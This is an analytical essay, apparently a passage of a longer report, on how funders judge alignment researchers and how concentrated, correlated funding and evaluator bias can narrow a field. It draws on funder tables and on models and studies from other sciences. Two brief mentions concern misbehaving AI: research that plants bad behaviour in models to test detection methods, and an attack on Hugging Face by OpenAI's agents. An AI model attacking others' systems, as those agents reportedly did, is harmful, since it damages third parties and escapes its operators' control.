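An evaluator can look for habits that good researchers in any camp should have, such as being able to say what would change their mind. Applicant A might say that A will stop relying on the interpretability tools if they fail to find the planted behaviour in eight of ten models. B can't promise an experiment but can name a counterexample that would refute the proof, or a reason to think no trainable system could come close to satisfying its premises. An evaluator who accepts only experimental answers would reintroduce the bias.

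Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that a longer-term renewal of its grant to MIRI would probably require a stronger and more easily checked case for MIRI's relevance, impressive results from its newer machine learning work, or some other new benefit. This was more specific, and so more useful, than what most funders say, but the funder still had to rely on its own taste to decide which results were "impressive".

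Past changes of mind are harder to fake than promises, though evaluators tend to admire changes towards their own view. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long account by Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, describes how his views changed on the danger from AI, the promise of effective altruism's ideas and people, and how far to rely on metrics and feedback. An effective altruist would probably see these changes as a sign of good judgment, but a sceptic whose views he had moved away from might not. The evaluator should ask what evidence caused the change, and whether it would have justified the same change in someone from the opposite camp.

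Being able to explain the other side's view is another sign that someone works well. The economist Bryan Caplan (2011) proposed the ideological Turing test after fellow economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals. The Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* page gives his procedure. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them all for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

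In alignment, A could argue for agent foundations alongside five theorists, while other theorists judge which of the six is the outsider. Judges who were guessing would pick A one time in six. With 12 such judges, A would get two votes on average, and five or more only about 4% of the time, so five votes would be decent evidence that A doesn't understand theorists. B would take the same test by arguing for interpretability in front of experimentalists.

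Dewey came close to passing an informal version of this test. In 2017 he summarised MIRI's case for its theoretical work, and Soares called the summary decent and rephrased one of its steps. Dewey still gave the work only about a 10% chance of being very helpful. His low estimate is more credible because he understood the case, although he took far longer to understand it than an interviewer would have.

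Caplan warned, as quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the test is imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views. MIRI's views may be that idiosyncratic, since Soares said that MIRI chose its problems based on mathematical intuitions that are very hard to pass on. The test also rewards people who know the other camp's vocabulary, perhaps because they used to belong to that camp.

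Finally, an evaluator can ask which lines of work an applicant has abandoned and why. When an adviser suggested that a modular design might avoid one of MIRI's problems, Soares replied that MIRI had tried this and quickly found that it didn't help. An evaluator can recognize that as a good answer without believing that the problem matters. However, researchers often disagree about whether a line of work has failed. Some think Nanda's team showed good judgment when it gave up on fully reverse-engineering models, while others may think it gave up too soon. A fair evaluator would compare the work with the researchers' own goal and ask how long they continued after missing it.

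The case for these signs is based more on argument than measurement. Caplan reasoned that someone who can explain a position correctly and still rejects it gives others some reason to doubt it. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that people who can do this choose better problems. The MIRI case isn't evidence of this either, because nobody knows yet whose judgment was better. A fellowship could gather some evidence by scoring the three habits at admission and comparing the scores with later ratings from mentors outside the fellow's camp. It would need about 85 fellows to reliably detect a modest correlation of 0.3.

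### Whether a score can set aside the choice of problem

A critic could say that conditional scores don't measure research taste, because someone can do flawless work on a pointless problem. B's 9 may mean only that B is good at proofs. A careful designer of perpetual motion machines could also score 9 if the evaluator assumes that energy can come from nowhere.

One of the outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* judged MIRI this way. The reviewer called its researchers smart but thought they had no real feel for computer science, and found their choice of problems unexciting. The reviewer also admitted to not having read the papers carefully. Like the reviewer, Soares treated the choice of problems as central. He defended it by saying that MIRI deliberately looks for questions poorly suited to established methods, because easy discoveries may remain there.

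The objection is correct about the choice of agenda. A funder who ignored it would have no way to turn down the perpetual motion machine, so the probability rating has to count in project decisions. If evaluators could estimate that probability well, their estimates would also be some of their best evidence of an applicant's taste. But on the big questions about alignment, the estimates mostly reflect the evaluators' own worldviews, and by the agreement formula, an unreliable evaluator can learn little about a person from them.

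Conditional scores can still reflect a researcher's choice of problems, because an agenda leaves many problems open and some are better choices than others. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* accepted that studying reasoning in a simplified setting was natural, but objected that the paper proved what a system would do eventually, when a real system has to act in a limited time. This is a criticism of the choice of problem, and a theorist could agree with it. An execution rating should include such judgments. For B, that means asking whether a real system might roughly satisfy the proof's premises or whether they merely make the proof easy.

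The method also lets a sceptic choose fairly among people with the same agenda. If another theorist has an execution score of 6, B scores higher whether the evaluator gives theory a probability of 0.2 (1.8 to 1.2) or 0.8 (7.2 to 4.8). A funder who expects little from theory but sets aside some money for it can still pick the best theorist.

Separate scores are most useful for decisions about a person instead of a project, because fellows often change agendas and their skill may carry over. Suppose the evaluator who trusts experiments thinks B would be just as good at A's kind of work, and so would score 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 after switching. That evaluator should prefer B for a fellowship if B's chance of switching is above 41%, even though A has the better project today. If B's skill at experiments would be only 6, the chance has to be above 73%.

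## What happens when a few funders judge most applicants

A grantmaker who doubts theory and turns down B's proof does little harm if B can take it to another funder who has enough money and a different view of theory. How often such a funder exists depends on how many funders there are, how large they are and how much they think alike.

### Where the money comes from

The most detailed public count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where donors fund public proposals, so it appears in its own list. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026:

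| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 54% | Mostly on set topics |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13% | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 11% | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 5% | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | 5% | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 3% | Yes |
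| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2% | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About $15M | $40M | 2% | No |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | 3% | Four of the five |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient gave 72% of the listed money in 2025 and would give 54% in 2026.

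Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the squares, so a single funder would score 1. The funders in the table scored 0.54 in 2025, equivalent to 1.8 funders of equal size. The 2026 estimates give 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. Under American merger guidelines, a market scoring above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

Coefficient Giving's share of funding is falling even though its own spending is growing very fast. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The other funders, especially the OpenAI Foundation, expect to grow faster.

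All of these numbers are rough. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and leaving out its $250 million would raise Coefficient's share to 62%. Manifund's estimate of Longview's 2026 giving fell from $350 million in July to $200 million in November. Some donors' money also appears under more than one funder's name. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and offered about $5 million for the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund. Counted by donor, his share is about 56%.

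The table also leaves out governments and AI companies' own safety teams, which employ many alignment researchers. Someone who wants a job at Google DeepMind doesn't need any of these funders, so the figures best describe independent researchers and nonprofits that rely on them.

People whom no grantmaker already knows have fewer funders to choose from than the table suggests. Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and AISTOF mostly find projects themselves, and Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals. The six funders that take general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient also accepts proposals, but mainly in response to its own calls for proposals.

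Newcomers who want a small grant are now most likely to apply to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026. Coefficient closed its programme for people changing careers in September and sends those applicants to BlueDot, which it supports with $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot's rapid grants average about $3,000, so it gives out a tiny share of the money, but it probably judges more applicants than any other funder in the table.

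### When every funder says no

Suppose a promising applicant approaches four funders, each of whom wrongly rejects such people half the time. If they judge independently, all four reject the applicant with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

Now suppose that in six cases out of ten the four funders all follow one shared view, which is wrong about the applicant half the time, and that in the other four cases they judge independently. Their decisions then have a correlation of 0.6, and all four reject the applicant with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.0625, or about 33%. Each funder is as accurate as before, but the applicant is about five times as likely to get no funding because the funders now make their mistakes together.

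A standard formula treats n evaluators with correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4, independent evaluators. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation barely helps, because even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

The next table also includes a weak applicant, whom each funder accepts by mistake 10% of the time.

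| Correlation | Independent evaluators that four are worth | Promising applicant gets nothing | Weak applicant gets a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 19% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 46% | 12% |

Agreement among funders also has a benefit, because a poor project has fewer chances to find a funder who likes it. This matters in alignment, where some projects could do harm. The risk that the most optimistic of many funders will back a harmful project is called the unilateralist's curse.

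When funders' judgments are correlated, several rejections are also weaker evidence against an applicant. Suppose 30% of applicants are promising, and funders reject promising ones 50% of the time and weak ones 90% of the time. After one rejection, the chance that an applicant is promising falls to 19%. After four, it falls to 4% if the rejections are independent, but only to 15% if they have a correlation of 0.6. A fifth funder, or an employer looking at a CV without grants, would greatly underestimate the chance that the applicant is promising if they treated the four rejections as separate opinions.

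### How far funders' mistakes coincide

The 0.6 is invented, because nobody has measured the correlation between alignment funders' judgments. The TASTE raters, working alone, agreed on 53% of comparisons, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 and hints that funders' judgments may also be weakly correlated. Four funders with that correlation would be equivalent to 3.4 independent ones, and an applicant turned down by one would have good reason to try the others.

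But those raters were comparing similar proposals for empirical work. Funders also decide which areas to support at all, and a funder who has ruled out an area will reject every applicant in it. If four funders doubt that theory can help in time, all four will reject B. The correlation is probably low for choices within an agenda and much higher for choices between agendas, where viewpoint bias does most of its harm.

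Funders also share people and information, so a few people's opinions can reach an applicant's file several times. According to Manifund, the head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and AISTOF's founder sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences, another funder. Lightcone imports applications first sent to Manifund or to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. Coefficient tells donors about Longview and AISTOF, and it has paid for MATS, whose fellows then apply to the other funders. Each of these links makes sense because grantmakers with relevant knowledge are scarce.

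Coefficient Giving's internal rules may allow more variety in its judgments of applicants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An applicant's chances then depend more on one person's taste, but grantmakers are also freer to differ from one another. Coefficient Giving also says that its AI teams cover different themes and hedge across different forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. How much variety this produces depends on whether the organisation hires people with different worldviews.

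### Applicants learn what funders want

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical research. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 areas, marked eight as favourites and warned of a high bar for three others. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those three and, ideally, to choose a favourite. Applicants first submitted a statement of no more than 300 words.

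The funder's preferences suited Applicant A very well, since one of its favoured topics was work that plants bad behaviour in a model and tests whether standard methods catch it. Applicant B's proof would probably have counted as a new approach to aligning superintelligence, one of three areas where the funder set a high bar. The other two were conceptual work on AI risk and more transparent model designs.

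Open Philanthropy said openly that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of what mattered most. It is reasonable for a funder to specialise in this way, since people judge familiar work better. But it also means that a theorist who was refused learned little about the quality of the proposal.

A published list of a funder's favourite topics saves applicants a good deal of wasted effort, and keeping those preferences secret would be worse, because insiders would learn them anyway. But the list also makes applicants' choice of topic weaker evidence of how good they are, just as introductory courses made fluent vocabulary weaker evidence. Suppose that without the list, 60% of good applicants and 30% of weak ones would choose a favourite topic, and that with it, 80% of the remaining applicants in each group would switch to one. If 30% of all applicants are good,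 the chance that someone who chose a favourite topic is good falls from 46% to 31%.

The funder also gets a misleading picture of the field. In this example, 39% of applicants would have proposed one of the funder's favourite topics before the list, and 88% do afterwards. A grantmaker who forgets that the list caused this change might conclude that most researchers have come to share the funder's view. Other funders looking for promising directions will see the same concentration of researchers and may treat it as independent support for the first funder's topics.

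Organisations adapt as well. An adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A recruiting post from Coefficient's AI staff, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), says that investigators often steer and reshape the proposals they receive. Increasingly, the staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and then look for a founder.

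This may well produce better projects, but it makes the founder's research taste harder to judge, because the funder helped choose the problem. If the project succeeds and the founder later applies to a different funder, the record will show good execution of somebody else's idea, much like a junior researcher's papers. An evaluator could ask which parts of a past project the applicant proposed and which they argued against.

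### Whether more large funders would help

The adviser who recalled those meetings has argued that two funders the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as large. Organisations are fragile when their survival depends on one programme officer's decision. A single funder's blind spots also become the whole field's, and colleagues in one office find it harder to hedge against them than people in separate organisations do. If the main funder suffered a scandal or lost its fortune, no other could replace it. The FTX Foundation supplied a much smaller share of the money, yet its collapse in 2022 did great damage. The adviser acknowledges a conflict of interest, because the advisory firm and small fund they run both stand to gain if donors spread their money around.

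The argument about blind spots applies most directly to viewpoint bias, and it depends on whom the second funder hires. Two funders with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 1.7 independent evaluators, and two with a correlation of 0.9 to only 1.05. If Coefficient split into two equal halves with the same staff and views, the concentration index for 2026 would fall from 0.33 to 0.18, but an applicant with an unfashionable agenda would gain nothing.

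Coefficient Giving accepts part of the argument in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), where it says that other funders can correct its blind spots and make new bets. It admits that it was slow to act on its view that more capable models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and says it was glad that AISTOF had already funded some of that research. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on Coefficient, though the article was also meant to attract donors.

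New donors don't always bring new judges, however. In 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all causes. A donor who follows that advice gives a nonprofit a second source of income in case the first disappears, but Coefficient's judgment still determines who gets the money.

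Other funders' decisions can also limit what Coefficient gives. Many of its main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so each dollar from another funder can let them accept about one more from Good Ventures. A refusal from a smaller funder can therefore cost these groups about twice the grant they applied for.

### Complaints about what goes unfunded

Researchers who favour theory complain that Coefficient relies on AI systems to help solve alignment while neglecting the mathematics and philosophy needed to ask those systems the right questions. They add that Coefficient's size makes the whole subject look covered. Many of them would benefit from more funding for theory, but they could still be right. The 2025 call gives their complaint some support, since two of the three areas with a high bar were conceptual work and new approaches to superintelligence.

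The same call also weakens the complaint. Open Philanthropy argued there that techniques for superhuman systems would probably need a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It invited theoretical work on how models generalise, without setting a high bar, and one of its favourite topics was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure. In 2026 Coefficient gave its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. It also gave an initial $10 million to a mathematician setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient clearly doesn't reject mathematics, though the narrower claim that agent foundations is underfunded may still be true.

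B has other options, though small ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI's case for theory, are among the 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports exactly B's subject. In its first round it gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and the average grant of $16,500 would pay for a few months of B's time, but not for a team.

The head of a Washington political advocacy group made a similar complaint after Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund turned his group down. He argued that grantmakers favour research over advocacy because most of them used to be researchers. By his count, grantmakers with a research background outnumbered those with political experience by almost four to one. His group badly needed the money, and his count depends on how he classified people's careers.

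His explanation is plausible, though it describes homophily of background more than of viewpoint, and the refusals don't prove it. Open Philanthropy doubted that the group was good at lobbying, and said it set an especially high bar for lobbying organisations because the tax treatment of donations to them makes their funding scarce. Longview Philanthropy reported supporting American policy advocacy in 2025 as an underfunded priority. Outsiders can't tell whether the three funders separately found the group weak or shared a mistake about it. Someone could check if the funders wrote down their reasons before talking to one another.

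### The case for a large funder

The obvious defence of concentrated funding is that the largest funder judges applicants better. Coefficient's recruiting post says its staff have more experience of AI safety grantmaking than anyone else. They have made hundreds of grants since 2015, have seen the results and often have private information about grantees.

In the comments, a reader who has sometimes evaluated applications for SFF wrote that SFF recruits people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars using common sense about which organisations seem good. If that works, the reader argued, Coefficient should be able to find grantmakers easily, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that many SFF grants go to groups Coefficient already supports, but that in some cases private information made the grantmaker doubtful, and people with more time might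 have decided differently.

Funders have good reason to share facts. If Coefficient knows that a project failed and SFF doesn't, telling SFF will improve SFF's decision. Sharing verdicts is riskier, because a smaller funder that hears only that Coefficient has doubts may adopt them without knowing whether they come from evidence or from a different worldview.

How much grantmakers' experience is worth depends on how good their feedback has been. They can learn from it whether a team finishes its work, hires well or is honest about setbacks. They learn much less about whether an agenda will help with future systems. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that its early bets on AI look quite prescient. Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI chose Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start,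 as one of two groups to analyse the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

This is meaningful evidence because someone other than the funder made the choice. But Redwood had also received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, and nobody knows what the groups without such support would have achieved with it. Funding also contributes to success, so a dominant funder will tend to find that the agendas it backed did well. One commenter on the recruiting post called Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI fairly terrible in hindsight.

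The readers also disagreed about whom Coefficient hires. The grantmaker said several successful recruits had come straight from university, and another reader replied that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. If that is true, a larger staff may not bring a wider range of views, though this is no reason to doubt the recruits' ability.

### New money from AI companies

The balance between funders could change soon. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. It is unknown how much of the money will go to AI safety.

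If the donors set up separate foundations with their own staff, funding will become less concentrated. If they hand the money to established advisers, it could become more concentrated. People who grew rich at one AI company may share many of its assumptions about alignment, for instance that it is possible to build frontier models safely. They could disagree about much else, and Berger denies that Coefficient is an "Anthropic Foundation". But a dozen new foundations with similar donors would add fewer than a dozen independent judges.

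Funders' budgets may also rise and fall together. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's other main donor, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, several funders could cut their grants at the same time, leaving an organisation with four donors about as exposed as an organisation with one.

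### When funders use the same AI to screen applications

Funders who use the same software can make the same mistakes, even if their evaluators have nothing in common. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool. Each can rank candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm available to both. Because the algorithm is more accurate, each firm may do better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on their own evaluators.

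To see where the loss comes from, suppose the readers at each of the four funders reject 30% of promising applicants, while an AI tool rejects only 20%.

| How the four funders screen | Each funder misses | Promising applicant rejected by all four |
|---|---|---|
| Own readers, independent | 30% | 0.8% |
| Own readers, correlation 0.3 | 30% | 10% |
| Own readers, correlation 0.6 | 30% | 18% |
| All use the same AI tool | 20% | 20% |

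Every funder has good reason to switch to the tool because it makes fewer mistakes than their readers. After they all switch, the share of promising applicants whom every funder rejects rises from under 1% to 20% if the readers' judgments were independent. If the readers' judgments had a correlation of 0.6, the share rises only from 18% to 20%, and the tool is probably worth having. The harm from switching therefore depends on how independent the readers' judgments were.

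Using tools from different companies may not restore that variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Funders who each choose the best available model may therefore get nearly the same judgments.

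These errors were on questions with known answers, which is a different task from judging research taste. The models in TASTE performed close to chance at judging taste. A funder who used one of them to reject proposals would gain little information, and if other funders did the same, they could all reject the same unlucky applicants. If one funder had adjusted a tool to its own past scores, anyone who borrowed the tool would also be applying that funder's preferences.

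Some screening is already automatic. Manifund reports that Coefficient filters out submissions to Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new organisations, if they appear to be AI-generated or are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This is a much more modest task than judging taste, but it can still wrongly exclude someone who used a model to tidy up clumsy English. If several funders used the same detector, that person would be rejected by all of them without learning why.

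Funders can check a filter with little extra reading by having a person review a random sample of the applications it rejects. In a 2026 round at grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, 143 of 581 applications were screened out. Reading one in ten of those would have meant about 14 extra applications. A sample that small would miss rare errors, but if about a fifth of the rejections were mistakes, it would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

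## How fields lose viewpoints over time, and what other disciplines show

Applicants rejected by every funder usually leave the field and never judge anyone else. Successful applicants often go on to supervise fellows, review proposals or advise funders, sometimes within a few years. If evaluators favour people who share their views, even slightly and unintentionally, the next set of evaluators will hold those views more uniformly than the last and will have more influence over the set after that.

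Losing a viewpoint can be good for a field. Astronomers no longer include anyone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, and astronomy is better for it. But the same process could also remove a correct view.

### How a worse theory can win

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, work out when this could happen. Their model has two paradigms, each made up of theories and the questions and methods that go with them. One, called Better, describes the world more accurately than the other, called Worse, but nobody knows which is which. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. A randomly chosen senior scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent post. Students who succeed go on to train and judge others, and the rest leave.

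Suppose first that unbiased evaluators judge candidates only by the quality of their research. Better scientists, those with the better paradigm, do better work on average, but quality is a noisy guide to paradigm. Evaluators therefore reject a Better candidate with probability α and accept a Worse one with probability β. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β, the probability of rejecting a Worse candidate, the power of the science.

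They then add a bias ε. Evaluators multiply their chance of rejecting a Better candidate by 1 − ε if they hold the Better paradigm themselves, and by 1 + ε if they hold the Worse one. They adjust their chance of accepting a Worse candidate in the same way. With α = 0.5, β = 0.45 and ε = 0.2, the chances of success are:

| Evaluator's paradigm | Accepts a Better candidate | Accepts a Worse candidate |
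|---|---|---|
| Better | 60% | 36% |
| Worse | 40% | 54% |

If σ is the share of senior scientists who hold the Better paradigm, a Better candidate's chance of success exceeds a Worse candidate's by

1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

which here equals −0.14 + 0.38σ. That is negative when σ is below 37%. A Better candidate is then so likely to face a hostile evaluator that the advantage of doing better work disappears.

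The Worse paradigm takes over under two conditions. Power must be lower than α + ε/(1 + ε), which is 0.67 in this example, and the Better paradigm must start with a share of senior scientists below

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β)ε)]

which is 37%. If power is higher than 0.67, the Better paradigm wins from any starting point.

To see how this unfolds, suppose that each generation of senior scientists trains equal numbers of candidates and then retires. Akerlof and Michaillat let people retire at different times, which changes the speed but not the winner. The table gives the share who hold the Better paradigm:

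| Bias and power | At the start | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.2, power 0.55 | 30% | 23% | 12% | 1% |
| Bias 0.2, power 0.55 | 45% | 57% | 81% | Over 99% |
| No bias, power 0.55 | 30% | 42% | 55% | 78% |
| Bias 0.2, power 0.70 | 30% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Weak evidence only slows progress when evaluators are unbiased, as the economist Milton Friedman had argued, but it can reverse progress when they are biased. Supporters of the Worse paradigm are no more biased than their rivals, and when they win, it is only because they started with more people. The Better paradigm needs a starting share of supporters above σ* to win. If evaluators can barely tell the two kinds of work apart, σ* rises to one half however small the bias is, so whichever paradigm starts with a majority wins.

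Akerlof and Michaillat report that the worse paradigm can still win when a committee decides, when Better scientists are the more biased side, or when Better scientists train more students. Stronger evidence can reverse the losing side's decline. In the first row of the table, power would have to rise from 0.55 to about 0.63 after ten generations for the share of Better scientists to start growing again.

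I think the model's weakest assumption is that nobody ever changes their mind. In that first row, the Better share never falls by more than about two points in a generation, so it would grow if a net 3% of the majority switched to the Better paradigm each generation. Scientists do switch. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. Whether conversions help depends on what drives them. *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* points out that scientists who respond to the truth may bring their colleagues with them, but that some approaches lead people away from the truth, and only very strong evidence will bring them back.

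The historical cases that Akerlof and Michaillat describe suggest two reasons why power can be low. The first is that a field may lack a decisive test. Copernicus published his Sun-centred model in 1543, but it won few converts until Kepler's work on orbits and, after 1609, Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus. The second is that test results may have little effect on who becomes senior. Doctors had a decisive test of bloodletting, but they promoted trainees for carrying out current practice well. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett reported no deaths among 105 pneumonia patients treated without bloodletting, when more than a third had died under the standard treatment. A leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting in 1909. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Akerlof and Michaillat chose them to fit.

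Methods can spread in the same way. *The natural selection of bad science* describes how a tradition whose flawed methods produce more positive results can crowd out others in the job market and in journals, even if its members are honestly trying to do good work. Akerlof and Michaillat's *Beetles*, an earlier version of the model, also covers hierarchical organisations, where people with the wrong ideas can take over the top positions. An AI company that promotes its own safety researchers could be at risk of this.

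### What happened when eminent scientists died

Azoulay and colleagues studied how a field changes after a leading figure dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Using a program that compares articles by their subject terms, titles and abstracts, they found 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, and compared how publication changed in the two groups after each death. Publication trends in the two groups had been similar beforehand.

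After a star's death, their former collaborators published about 21% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9% more, and after five years their growth had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their increase was largest, at about 38%, for articles that ended up in the most cited 1% for their year, and there was no increase for articles in the least cited quarter.

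Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and they rarely cited the star's subfield. In the model, a minority inside the field grows or shrinks, whereas here people from other fields came in after the star had gone.

The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a star in the star's own subfield, and the effect was indeed larger after the deaths of the more eminent stars. Collaborators may have kept outsiders away even after a star died. Among the more eminent stars, publication by non-collaborators rose by 14% in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators sat on NIH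 panels, but showed no rise where more of them did. These are only correlations, since subfields with well-placed collaborators may differ in other ways.

This is good evidence that a dominant figure can affect who enters a field without rejecting anyone. A funder who looked for bias only in decisions on applications would miss this effect. For example, a physicist with an unusual idea about corrigibility might never apply for an alignment grant because a well-known researcher has called that approach hopeless.

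But the study doesn't show that the stars were wrong or that their deaths improved science. The newcomers mostly didn't overturn earlier findings, and their total output didn't rise, because they did less work elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a field in its early years by giving people shared assumptions to build on. Alignment is young enough for that argument to apply. They also warn against applying their results to other fields, which may depend less on small groups of collaborators.

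### Political views in psychology

Psychologists have argued about a similar loss of viewpoints in their discipline. *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the 1920s American psychology professors were about as likely to vote Republican as Democrat in presidential elections. By 2006, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than 11 to 1. The early figures rely on professors' later memories of their votes, and party membership was a weaker sign of ideology then than it is now, but the shift is too large for either problem to explain.

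Inbar and Lammers (2012) surveyed social psychologists through their professional society's mailing list. Of the 292 who took part, 85% called themselves liberal and 6% conservative. Conservatives made up 10% of the faculty respondents but only 2% of the graduate students and postdocs. The feedback loop would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if conservative students preferred other careers. Duarte and colleagues think self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination all contributed.

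The best-known evidence of discrimination comes from the same survey. Nearly a fifth of respondents said they would be at least somewhat inclined to mark down a paper that took a conservative perspective, and nearly a quarter said this of a grant application. More than a third said they would be inclined to choose the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates. The hiring result is the most damaging because the candidates were described as equal, whereas a reviewer could claim to have found a real flaw in a paper.

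These are answers about imagined cases from people who chose to respond, so they can't show how often anyone discriminates. They could overstate discrimination, since respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject, or understate it, since few people like to admit a bias. Duarte told Pacific Standard, in *Is a Liberal Bias Hurting Social Psychology?*, that nearly all of a small graduate programme's faculty had turned against him over a blog post criticising a former president, but this is only his account of a single case.

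Duarte and colleagues argue that a field without dissenters may not correct its mistakes, because its members' values get into the way they ask questions. They don't think most studies are wrong, even on political subjects. In one study of the "denial of environmental realities", participants counted as deniers partly by disagreeing that a major environmental catastrophe would come soon if things continued on their present course. This is a vague prediction, and a person can doubt it without denying any fact. A fellowship could make the same mistake with a test of "understanding alignment" that marks applicants down for doubting that future AIs will seek power.

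Crawford (2015) notes in *Political diversity in social psychology* that the journal published the article with 33 commentaries from scholars in several disciplines. Some objected that the field's Democratic majority doesn't show that its findings lean left, and others that conservatism isn't the viewpoint the field most needs. In their reply, *It may be harder than we thought*, Crawford, Duarte and colleagues (2015) kept their main conclusion but were less confident that it would be easy to act on.

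Reinero and colleagues (2020), a team that included people on both sides of the dispute, tested one part of the claim. They had doctoral students and members of the public rate how liberal or conservative the findings were in 194 psychology papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. Neither a liberal nor a conservative slant made a finding less likely to replicate, but there was modest evidence that papers with a strong slant in either direction replicated less often.

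This counts against the idea that liberal psychologists have accepted a lot of poor work that suits their views. But it doesn't rule out bias in how researchers ask questions. The study of environmental denial could replicate perfectly, because the same people would disagree with the same vague statement each time, but it would still be wrong to call their disagreement denial. Replication also can't reveal questions that nobody thought to study, which are probably the greater danger for alignment.

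In 2025 the dispute moved from journals into American politics. The Trump administration demanded that Harvard let an outside body audit every department for viewpoint diversity, among other conditions for keeping federal research money. Harvard refused, the government froze more than $2 billion in funding, and a federal judge later ruled against the freeze. A funder that requires viewpoint diversity has to decide which viewpoints count, and its own worldview can influence that choice.

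### A funding rule and British economics

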